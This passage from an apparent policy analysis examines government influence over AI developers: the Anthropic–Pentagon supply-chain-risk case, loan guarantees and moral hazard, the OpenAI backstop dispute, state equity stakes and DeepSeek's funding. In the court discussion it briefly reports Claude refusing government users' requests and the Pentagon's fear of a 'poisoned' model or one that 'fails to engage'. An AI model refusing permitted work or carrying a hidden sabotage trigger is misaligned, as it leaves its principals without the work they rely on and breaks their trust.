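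In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the defence statute applies to covert acts such as hacking, and that a company that argues openly about contract terms is not an adversary. The Pentagon had first suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, so the government argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin answered that many defence software suppliers could do the same. Anthropic differed from them in its public criticism, and she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for it. Hegseth had also skipped required steps, including a risk assessment by the department's intelligence under secretary. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating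 with the company.

The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the defence statute. They upheld the other designation because they read the word "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and Claude had more than once failed to do what government users asked. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

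The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. The incident the government repeatedly raised in Lin's court involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority's broader point doesn't depend on that incident, because whoever trains a model shapes what it will do, and a buyer cannot check every case in advance.

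Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts, so it should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation. She wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" does not qualify (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading better explains why Congress included the words "sabotage" and "maliciously", since almost any sabotage would already count as manipulation in the majority's sense.

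The courts also disagreed about motive. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's advocacy for AI safety. Lin reasoned that if officials truly feared sabotage, they would not have kept pursuing a deal with the company after the ban. Both inferences can be right, since the contract dispute may explain why the Pentagon wanted to drop Anthropic, and anger at the company's public stance may explain why it went so much further.

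On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the panel turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction, and the court grants few such requests.

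For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, while other agencies may still buy from Anthropic. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two at issue in court.

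### What the rivals accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Axios reported that xAI had by then accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. OpenAI said the agreement permits all lawful purposes but rules out domestic mass surveillance. It said the agreement also bars the AI from independently controlling autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, and that OpenAI would keep running its own safety systems on the deployment.

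Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken over his customer, which is some reason to doubt his verdict. But the two companies' positions did differ, because a limit that follows law and department policy changes whenever officials change the policy. Anthropic wanted limits that could not be lifted without its agreement, and the Pentagon objected to this.

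### The Defense Production Act as compulsory purchase

The Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's 2023 reporting rule, would have let Hegseth compel Anthropic to make a sale it could otherwise refuse. Under the Act's priority power, the government can require a company to accept a defence order it can fill, and to fill it ahead of other orders. The government pays for the order, and the Act protects the company from claims by customers whose orders it delays. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

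The power applies most clearly when an agency wants priority access to a model that the developer already sells. Hegseth wanted Claude without the two restrictions, and the law is unclear on whether the power extends that far. The government could argue that the restrictions amount to refusing part of an order, which the Act exists to override. Anthropic could argue that they are terms of sale. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms, and these two restrictions had applied to the Pentagon from the start.

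An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. A supplier may also reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic does not sell a model trained to run autonomous weapons. The company could add a free-speech objection if a court treated training choices as expression. The government's best precedent is probably Trump's March 2020 order that General Motors, a carmaker, accept ventilator contracts. But GM had already started working on ventilators with a partner, so the order did little to test the limits of the power.

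It may also be hard to tell a change of terms from a change of model. Lin found that the Pentagon's usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. If so, the Pentagon only needed to remove a clause. The D.C. Circuit majority believed that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, in which case the Pentagon would have needed a different model and the cooperation of the people who build it.

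Hegseth chose the ban instead, so the courts did not have to decide any of this. Lin did use the threat as evidence against Hegseth, because he had proposed declaring Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he called it a danger to it.

### A commercial race with a military customer

Measured by pace and money, the race stayed commercial throughout. The four developers built their models for a mass market, and the Pentagon bought versions of them. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, investors put $81.3 billion into Anthropic's share offering on 19 November 2026. That is more than 400 times the $200 million ceiling of the contract the company had lost. An anchor customer could change this by paying for models that investors would not finance, but $200 million is far too little to pay for frontier models.

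The result is more mixed on the test of decisions. The Pentagon claimed the final say over how much risk to accept when using Anthropic's models, but it did not try to set how fast Anthropic trained them or when it released them. Anthropic thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the majority held that weighing such risks belongs to the president and the defense secretary. A military buyer probably fears defeat more than a software company does, and as the earlier illustration showed, that fear can outweigh a greater concern about accidents.

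Procurement matters most for how a rival government sees the developer. Freedom Bunker relays a CNBC report that US forces used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, and Al Jazeera reported its use in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A Chinese planner reading this has good reason to count Anthropic's models as part of American military power, whatever the company's terms of use. The public quarrel shows that Anthropic is not simply an arm of the state, but a cautious planner may give more weight to what happened when the company acted independently.

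### Do buyers change only how models are used?

One view is that a government buyer affects little beyond how its own staff use a model. Much of the Anthropic case supports this. The company kept its two restrictions, and its business kept growing. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. The government also still wanted the company's technology. In April, a few weeks after the ban, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos, and by June the Commerce Department was restricting foreign access to it.

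The opposing view is that exclusion disciplines the whole industry, including companies that never deal with the Pentagon directly. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the ban. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence. Contractors now have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, and it is unclear whether this restriction covers tools such as accounting software that runs on Claude. National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

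The majority's reasoning could also extend from how models are used to how developers build them. If training a restriction into a model counts as manipulation, a developer that wants government business has a reason not to train in restrictions that officials might dislike. National Law Review points out that the same logic could cover ordinary software, such as a service that cuts off customers who don't pay. Henderson described the choice this leaves a contractor as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

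So far, pressure from the government as a customer has shown up in contract terms. xAI and OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, but they might have done so even if Anthropic had not been punished, and xAI agreed before the ban. There is no public evidence yet that fear of exclusion has led a developer to remove a safeguard from its general models or to train faster. Such evidence would be hard to find, since a company that drops a planned restriction has no reason to announce it.

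Anthropic's experience is also a poor guide to how other developers would cope. It could afford to lose the Pentagon's business because it had billions in other revenue and investors eager to buy its shares. A smaller developer that relied on the government for a fifth of its income, as xAI might have in 2025, would find it much harder to refuse the government's demands. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the risks of AI among the people who understand the technology best. If they are right, the government could know less about the weaknesses of the models it buys.

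## Subsidies and loan guarantees

Unlike a purchase, a subsidy gives the government no product, so the government's influence depends on how the money changes the developer's decisions. Grants, tax credits and cheap public computing lower the cost of a project. A loan guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing because the public pays if the project fails.

### Lowering the cost

A grant can lead to a project that investors would otherwise refuse to fund. Nobody would build a data centre that costs 100 and earns 95, but somebody might with a grant of 10. Officials choose who gets the grant and can pay it out in stages. The grant is worth the same to the developer whether the project does well or badly, so it doesn't by itself encourage the developer to take more risk.

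A tax credit returns part of whatever a company chooses to spend. Officials don't pick the projects, and the treasury can't fix the total in advance. The Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, from the CHIPS Act, refunds 35% of the cost of American chip factories. In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the White House to work with Congress on extending the credit to AI servers and data centres (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI and its partners were then close to committing $500 billion to their data-centre programme, Stargate. If all of that had qualified, the treasury would have given up $175 billion. Much of the spending probably would not have qualified, but the credit on even a tenth of it would be far more than the Pentagon pays for models. The existing credit covers only construction that starts by the end of 2026, which rewards companies for building sooner.

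Cheap access to publicly owned computers is a subsidy in kind. The developer can't spend it on salaries or dividends, and the agency that owns the machines decides whose work runs first. This access matters most to universities and small companies, because a frontier developer usually needs far more chips than a public computing centre can spare.

### How a guarantee moves the loss

In a simple example, a project costs 100, and its owners put in 20 and borrow 80. Owners and lenders care only about average returns, and lenders charge interest only to cover possible default. A safe plan returns 120 for certain. A risky plan returns 180 or 40 with equal odds, an average of 110, so it is worse overall.

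Lenders who can see which plan the owners will follow charge more for the riskier one. Under the safe plan, they ask for 80 back and the owners keep 40. The risky plan fails half the time, leaving lenders with only 40, so they must demand 120 when it succeeds. The owners then keep either 60 or nothing. That averages 30, less than the 40 they keep under the safe plan, so they choose the safe plan.

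With a full government guarantee, lenders get their 80 back whatever happens. Under the risky plan, the owners keep either 100 or nothing, an average of 50, and the public pays 40 half the time. The guarantee creates moral hazard because the owners now prefer the risky plan, which earns them 10 more on average but costs the public an average of 20.

The terms of the guarantee can change the result:

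| Terms | Owners' average return, safe plan | Owners' average return, risky plan | Owners choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 40 | 30 | Safe |
| Full guarantee | 40 | 50 | Risky |
| Guarantee of 90% of the lenders' shortfall | 40 | 49 | Risky |
| Full guarantee, but owners may borrow only 50 | 70 | 65 | Safe |
| Full guarantee, and the state takes half of what owners earn above 40 | 40 | 35 | Safe |

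Leaving lenders with a tenth of the loss hardly helps, because the owners would return to the safe plan only if the guarantee covered less than a third of the shortfall. Limits on borrowing work better, because owners with more of their own money in the project lose more when it fails. In this example, the owners stop preferring the risky plan once they can borrow no more than 60. A flat fee would repay the treasury but wouldn't change their choice, since they would pay it under either plan.

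In practice, lenders often can't see which plan a company will follow. Its owners can then promise a safe plan, borrow at a low interest rate and switch to a riskier one, whether or not a government backs the loan. Banks protect themselves with inspections, collateral and conditions on what the borrower may do. A guarantee removes much of their reason to take these precautions, so the government has to check on the borrower itself.

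There is evidence from banking that state guarantees encourage risk-taking. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) found that after the European Union forced Germany to end state guarantees for its savings banks, the banks cut off their riskiest borrowers.

### The soft budget constraint

A company may take the same risks without a written guarantee if it expects a rescue. The economist János Kornai developed this idea in the 1970s from watching state-owned firms in socialist Hungary. A firm has a soft budget constraint if someone, usually the state, regularly covers its losses through subsidies, tax relief or easy credit, and a hard one if continued losses will eventually close it. Managers who expect such support worry less about costs and are quicker to expand.

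Governments find it hard to refuse such rescues, even when they meant to. Suppose a state has put 80 into a project that will now return only 30, and only if someone spends another 20 to finish it. The 80 is gone either way, so spending 20 to get 30 is sensible, but the whole project will have cost 100 and returned 30. The economists Dewatripont and Maskin built a well-known model of this problem in 1995. If a developer expects the second payment, it has less reason to abandon a bad project early or to avoid starting one.

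### Does financial risk mean accident risk?

A developer can lose a lot of money on a harmless model that nobody buys, so financial risk does not always involve a risk of accidents. It does when the same shortcut affects both, for instance when skipping months of testing could either win the market or cause a disaster that bankrupts the company. A loan guarantee then gives the owners less reason to be careful, because it replaces some of their own money with publicly guaranteed debt.

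A guarantee that reduces what a company would lose in an accident may not change what the company does. The firm in the earlier illustration would work carefully only if it stood to lose more than 185. It stood to lose 50, so a guarantee that cut its loss to 30 would make no difference. But a firm that stood to lose 200 would work carefully, and would switch to fast work if a guarantee cut its loss to 150. By this reasoning, guarantees reduce safety most at developers that were careful because they had a lot to lose.

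A guarantee can also make a developer safer. A company that is running out of cash may release a model early because it needs the revenue, and a guaranteed loan lets it wait. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable US airlines, particularly smaller ones, tended to have more accidents. The comparison is loose, because an airline's accidents kill its own customers and regulators can ground its planes.

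Loan conditions could push owners towards caution. A government could release the money in stages, each after an independent safety evaluation, or make owners post a bond that they forfeit after a serious accident. A bond of 150 would raise the example firm's loss from 50 to 200, just enough to make careful work the better choice.

Enforcement is the weak point, because the officials who would have to stop the loan over a failed evaluation may also have to explain to Congress why the public lost its money. This gives them the same reason to keep going as the government with the half-finished project. An agency with no responsibility for repayment would be a better judge of the evaluation.

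### What Washington demanded of Lockheed and Chrysler

In 1971 the defence contractor Lockheed was running out of money while developing its TriStar airliner, whose engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, had collapsed. Congress authorized up to $250 million in loan guarantees, which the Senate approved by one vote. The treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission sat on a board that supervised the loans. Lockheed could not pay dividends until it had repaid the guaranteed loans, and the board had to demand changes in management if it found that imprudent managers had caused the trouble.

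Lockheed repaid the loans, and the government earned about $30 million in fees, but the company never made a profit on the TriStar. A guaranteed loan can be repaid even if it sustained a project that investors were right to doubt.

Congress demanded more from the carmaker Chrysler in a 1979 law. The law offered up to $1.5 billion in loan guarantees if banks, workers, suppliers, dealers and local governments together contributed about $2 billion. Workers gave up pay, and Chrysler had to submit its operating plans to a government board. The government also received warrants on 14.4 million shares. Chrysler borrowed $1.2 billion and repaid it in 1983, seven years early, and the government made $311 million from the warrants. Because warrants pay out only when a company does well, they reduce the owners' reward for gambling, as the last row of the table shows.

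Congress wrote these conditions to protect taxpayers' money, not to make planes or cars safer. The guarantees may even have given the government a reason to go easy on safety. In April 1981, while Chrysler still owed guaranteed loans, the Reagan administration postponed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, as part of a package to help the industry. The package covered every carmaker, so it can't be blamed on the guarantee, but a government that needs a company to survive will find requests for such relief harder to turn down.

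### The backstop dispute

In early November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at a Wall Street Journal event that she expected a federal "backstop" for the financing of the company's data centres, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* She described it as a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" (Wheeler 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). According to Storyboard18, she reasoned that a guarantee would lower OpenAI's borrowing costs and let it borrow more against its equity. In the worked example, borrowing 80 instead of 50 makes the risky plan attractive.

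OpenAI's chief financial officer withdrew her remark about a backstop the same day. She wrote in a post that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word "muddies the point", according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). On 6 November David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier companies and others would replace any that failed. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". A day later officials ruled out a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

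The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) reported that critics, including the AI commentator Gary Marcus, thought OpenAI's October letter contradicted Altman. In the letter, Lehane did ask for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees", but for manufacturers of products such as transformers, cables and copper. Only the tax credit would have gone directly to data centres. Altman called the credit "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", and he was right about the October letter.

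OpenAI's other requests are less consistent with his denial. According to PYMNTS, the company had argued in a September white paper for federal loan guarantees to help AI firms buy American-made chips. In March, as Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out, it had asked for tax credits, loans and other support for companies "building AI infrastructure", a group that includes OpenAI. Friar's remark stated more bluntly an idea that OpenAI had already raised in writing.

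Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the moral hazard objection in a letter to Sacks published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She cited OpenAI's loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three times its revenue, though part of that loss was an accounting revaluation. She suspected OpenAI of tying itself so closely to the wider economy that the government would have to rescue it. She offered no direct evidence of such a plan, and she wrongly described the guarantees in the October letter as support for OpenAI's data centres. But her argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, because lenders will expect a rescue if a large borrower's failure would hurt enough other people.

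Sacks's answer amounts to a promise of a hard budget constraint. The promise is persuasive if one developer fails because of its own mistakes, but less so if several fail together, for example because customers want far less computing than they built. The government would then face the choice that Kornai described, and his November 2025 post would not bind it.

### What Washington has granted since

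By late November 2026 Washington had not announced a guarantee of any frontier developer's own debts. Its support has gone mostly to the businesses around the developers. It turned grants to Intel into shares, and in November 2025 it lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years. Many states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax.

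The largest new source of credit is for exports. In May 2026 the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the government's export credit agency, launched a programme called ExportAI. EXIM (2026) said it would unlock "potentially billions" in financing for American AI sold abroad, but gave no firm total. The bank renamed the programme ExportSI after a September 2026 executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The programme offers loans and guarantees for chips, servers, models and applications. EXIM has loosened its rules on how much of a qualifying export must come from the United States, but says it still requires a reasonable assurance of repayment.

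The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* puts the bank's legal lending ceiling at $135 billion, of which it had used about $34.1 billion. The remaining $101 billion or so is available for exports of every kind and is not set aside for AI.

Export credit affects a developer less directly than the guarantee Friar described. In a typical deal, a foreign buyer borrows to pay for American technology. If the buyer defaults, the export credit bank covers the lender and the seller keeps its money. Any moral hazard lies mainly with the buyer, who may order more computing than it can use, and with the lender. The developer gains customers, which raises the expected profit from a capable model, but it still bears the loss if its next model fails. Export credit would be more like the guarantee Friar described if the developer owned part of the foreign data centre that borrowed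 the money.

A separate Commerce Department programme selects exporters for preferential treatment. On 16 November 2026 Commerce named the first 33 consortia, each offering a full package from chips to applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that they get help from US diplomats, faster export-control reviews and referrals to federal lenders. A referral does not guarantee a loan, and The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* notes that selection is not an export contract.

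The day before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to help them win foreign business from Chinese rivals (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*). Reuters could not verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. Three days after Commerce published its list of consortia, Stan still described the champions as yet to be named, so it is unclear how the two lists relate.

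The term usually means a company that a government protects and subsidizes at home. But the reported plan contains no domestic subsidy or promise of rescue, and it would apply the label to Anthropic while the Pentagon still considers the company a supply chain risk.

### Guidance funds and computing vouchers in China

China spends public money on AI companies far more openly. Its main tool is the government guidance fund, which channels state capital into favoured industries. Wang reports in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that these funds had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024, and that nearly a quarter of their capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. Commitments are larger than the sums paid in, and "AI-related" covers much more than language models. In January 2025 two ministries added a 60-billion-yuan fund dedicated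 to AI.

Guidance funds normally buy shares, as a state fund has in DeepSeek. They act as subsidies to the extent that the state accepts worse returns than a private investor would. That seems to happen often. Wang, who interviewed Chinese investors and company staff, describes officials and fund managers crowding into whatever sector Beijing favours. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many nearly identical. Some data centres have run at only 20% to 30% of capacity.

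Individual Chinese founders often face a very hard budget constraint despite state funding. National funds pass money to regional funds, which pass it to private managers, and each adds its own conditions. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. More than 80% of venture and private-equity deals contain a clause forcing the company to buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a stock-market listing. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable.

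Unlike the owners in the guarantee example, these founders can't push their losses onto the public. But they have a strong reason to hurry, because missing a listing date can cost them their own savings. Wang doesn't discuss model safety, so it's unclear whether that haste leads to less testing.

She argues more broadly that the waste serves a purpose. China had about 500 electric-vehicle ventures in the late 2010s. Roughly 400 closed, and the survivors became formidable exporters. Price competition has already cut the cost of using Chinese language models through an API by more than 90%. The comparison with electric vehicles works better for cheap, widely used models than for frontier models, where one training run can cost more than a small company's whole budget.

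Computing vouchers are a smaller subsidy that covers part of a company's bill for renting AI chips. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that at least 17 Chinese cities had promised them, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each. That can keep a start-up going for a while, but it isn't enough to develop a frontier model.

### Who pays when investors would stop

Private investors still fund AI development in the United States, so the question of whether the government would replace them has barely come up. If they stopped, current programmes would keep some foreign orders coming and some power plants running, but nobody has promised to pay for the next training run.

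Venture fundraising in China fell in 2024 to its lowest level in almost a decade, as foreign money left and Beijing tightened its rules on technology companies and private finance. State capital supplied 82% of the new money going into venture funds that year, so the state funded start-ups at a time when private investors would not. The largest developers depend less on state money. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than six times the size of the dedicated state fund.

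The Chinese funds may also show that a rival can influence the pace of spending. The ministries set up the AI fund days after Washington tightened its chip export controls, and Beijing enlarged its main chip fund after the release of ChatGPT. Timing alone is weak evidence, since officials must have prepared a fund of that size well before they announced it. OpenAI appealed to a similar fear of a rival in its October letter, which compared the 429 gigawatts of power capacity that China added in 2024 with the 51 that the United States added.

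These programmes give neither government much say in decisions about training or releasing a particular model. The Commerce Department chooses whose exports to promote, and Chinese officials choose sectors and set growth targets.

The champions label brings the American developers little money, but its greatest effect could be on how China sees them. In October 2026 Chinese state media said that Beijing had cleared the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models abroad. A foreign ministry choosing between a Chinese and an American package will now often hear from both countries' diplomats. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the US government backs OpenAI and Anthropic, although it has not promised to cover any of either company's debts.

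## Government as shareholder

A government that buys shares in a company becomes one of its owners, but owners do not all have the same rights. Dividends give owners a share of whatever profit the board decides to pay out. OpenAI and Anthropic pay none, so their owners make money only by selling shares for more than they paid. A vote lets an owner help choose directors and approve mergers. A board seat lets an owner's representative see plans, such as a model's release date, before the company carries them out. A veto lets its holder block a decision that everyone else supports, but not initiate one.

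Ordinary shareholders' votes carry less influence at frontier developers than at most companies. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, appoints all of its directors, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him most of the votes. A government that owned 5% of each company could not appoint a director at any of them unless it had negotiated for a board seat.

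### Intel, U.S. Steel and a levy on chips

The US government is Intel's largest shareholder, but its stake is mainly financial, since it is a passive investor with no board seat. Trend's *USA neuvažujú o podiele v Nvidii, zamerať sa chcú na kľúčové odvetvia* reports that the government received 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. That is about $20.50 a share. By April 2026 the stake was worth about $36 billion, an unrealized gain of $27 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's NVIDIA Stake Idea Puts His Estimated $6M-$71M Stock Holdings in Focus*.

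President Trump had power over Intel before the government owned any shares in it. A few days before the deal, he called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. By Trump's own account, he then suggested that Intel hand over 10% of the company, and Tan agreed. James McRitchie, an Intel shareholder, objected that a president should not be able to "take 10% of a company by threatening the CEO" (Quartz, *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*).

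The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government far more say. The company granted it in 2025 to win approval for its takeover by Nippon Steel, a Japanese rival, and the government paid nothing for it. The share lets the government veto the closure of production sites and certain other business decisions, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that U.S. Steel had dropped a plan to stop work at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the president would use the veto.

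The effect of a golden share on an AI race would depend on which decisions it covered. A veto over releasing a model or selling a company abroad could slow development or keep technology at home. The U.S. Steel veto instead keeps plants running that the company would rather close. A government that feared a rival might use an AI equivalent to forbid a developer to shut a data centre or abandon a training run.

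The government's levy on chip sales to China began in August 2025, when the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there in return for export licences. The licensing rule of January 2026 made such a payment a general condition for covered chips.

The 15% levy takes a share of revenue, while a shareholder has a claim on profit. If a chip sells for 100 and costs 60 to make and sell, the levy brings the government 15, while a 10% owner's share of the profit is at most 4. If the chip costs 90, the levy turns a profit of 10 into a loss of 5, and the company has no reason to sell it. An owner benefits from anything the company does well, but the levy raises money only when chips are sold to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a company that needs a licence from the government has little reason to sue it.

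The Cato Institute counts 41 companies in which the government has acquired a stake, including Intel and U.S. Steel, but the count does not measure how much influence the government has gained. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research group, put the total committed at about $10 billion in February 2026, according to CBS News. Most of the money went into Intel. The list also includes a $35.6 million deal for 10% of Trilogy Metals, a mineral exploration company. In May 2026 the government added nine quantum computer developers, including IBM, which also trains AI models, though not at the frontier.

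Congress authorized the government to buy into banks during the 2008 financial crisis, but it passed no such law for this portfolio. Tad DeHaven of Cato called the approach "ad hoc, completely improvised". It is also unclear how officials will track the stakes' value. Some Democrats, whose party won control of Congress in the November midterm elections, have signalled that they want to investigate.

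### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

According to a Bloomberg report that Deutscher cites, OpenAI itself first proposed a government stake to the White House more than a year before June 2026. That month, Trump confirmed that his administration was discussing stakes in AI companies and said such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing". Other major labs were reportedly part of the talks, which The Wire China described as being about buying stakes before the companies went public.

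On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the government a 5% stake in the company. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth $42.6 billion. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Sam Altman wanted other leading developers to give 5% as well. The shares would go into a government-run fund so that the public could benefit from the industry's growth. A 5% stake in Anthropic would have been worth $48.25 billion at the time. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might have needed an act of Congress.

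A gift of shares would bring OpenAI no cash, so it would not directly pay for more computing or faster training. A government that bought newly issued shares would be financing the developer, as the US government did with Intel. OpenAI could still gain from a gift if the government became less willing to let it fail. Gary Hufbauer, an economist at the Peterson Institute, said of the Intel deal that once a state has put money in, "the tendency is to give it more support". Nobody has shown that OpenAI had this in mind, but its owners would in effect be giving up 5% of the company in exchange for a more sympathetic government.

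Taking the same stake in every leading developer would partly answer DeHaven's objection that a referee should not own one of the teams. The government would have little reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic if it owned 5% of each. But it would still have a reason to favour the industry over people AI might harm, and companies in the fund over start-ups outside it.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a far larger public share, 50%. Half of the profits would be a substantial source of public revenue, but the stake would not automatically give the government equal control. OpenAI's foundation, for example, could still appoint every director unless Congress or the company changed that rule. If the shares carried ordinary voting rights, the government could block almost any proposal put to shareholders, and the arrangement would come close to nationalization.

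Trump said "I might" in October, but by the start of December 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced an agreement to give or sell shares to the US government. Nobody had settled the price, the voting rights or which agency would hold the shares.

### Nvidia's chief executive

The next candidate was Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier developers train on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a stake in August 2025 because he didn't think Nvidia needed financial support. When Trump was asked about one on CNBC on 23 November 2026, he said, "I would have loved it, but I don't want to get sued", but added that it was "probably not too late", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). He had reportedly raised the idea with officials in private but had not approached the company.

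The Intel deal would be hard to repeat. Washington paid for its Intel shares with money it had already promised the company, and it owes Nvidia no such grants. The investor commentary *Did President Trump Just Give Another Reason to Buy Nvidia Stock?* (finanzen.at, 2026) estimated that 10% of Nvidia would cost about $375 billion, over 40 times the price of the Intel stake. The government could instead demand shares in return for a permission Nvidia needs, such as an export licence. It got its golden share in U.S. Steel and its cut of chip sales in much the same way.

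The White House has influenced the choice of Nvidia's chief executive without the government owning a share. In November 2026 the board removed Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive, over alleged misconduct and began looking for a successor. Less than two weeks later it took him back, allegedly after intense White House lobbying, as Mint reported. Trump said that he "felt very strongly about it" and that Huang was essential to keeping the American lead over China in AI.

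The board may have had its own reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much the lobbying influenced the decision, but Nvidia's directors know that the administration decides which chips the company may sell abroad. No ordinary 10% shareholder could reverse a board's choice of chief executive within two weeks. The lobbying was also awkward for the White House, because US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, over the suspected diversion of restricted Nvidia chips to China. Lawmakers were preparing to question Huang about one of Megaspeed's former chief executives.

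### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

The best-documented case of a state buying into a leading AI developer is DeepSeek, in China. The company had long refused outside money and relied on High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In June 2026 it closed its first funding round, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) to pay for computing power and better staff benefits.

Liang was the largest investor in the DeepSeek deal, with about 20 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Early reports named the wrong state investor. In May, *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) identified the lead investor as the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a chip fund usually called the Big Fund, but the South China Morning Post corrected this after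 the deal closed.

The state fund that did invest was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, the 60-billion-yuan fund created in January 2025. It invested around $150 million, much less than it first planned, according to *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. It had at one point planned to lead the round. The third phase of the Big Fund helped set up the AI fund, which may explain why the two were confused.

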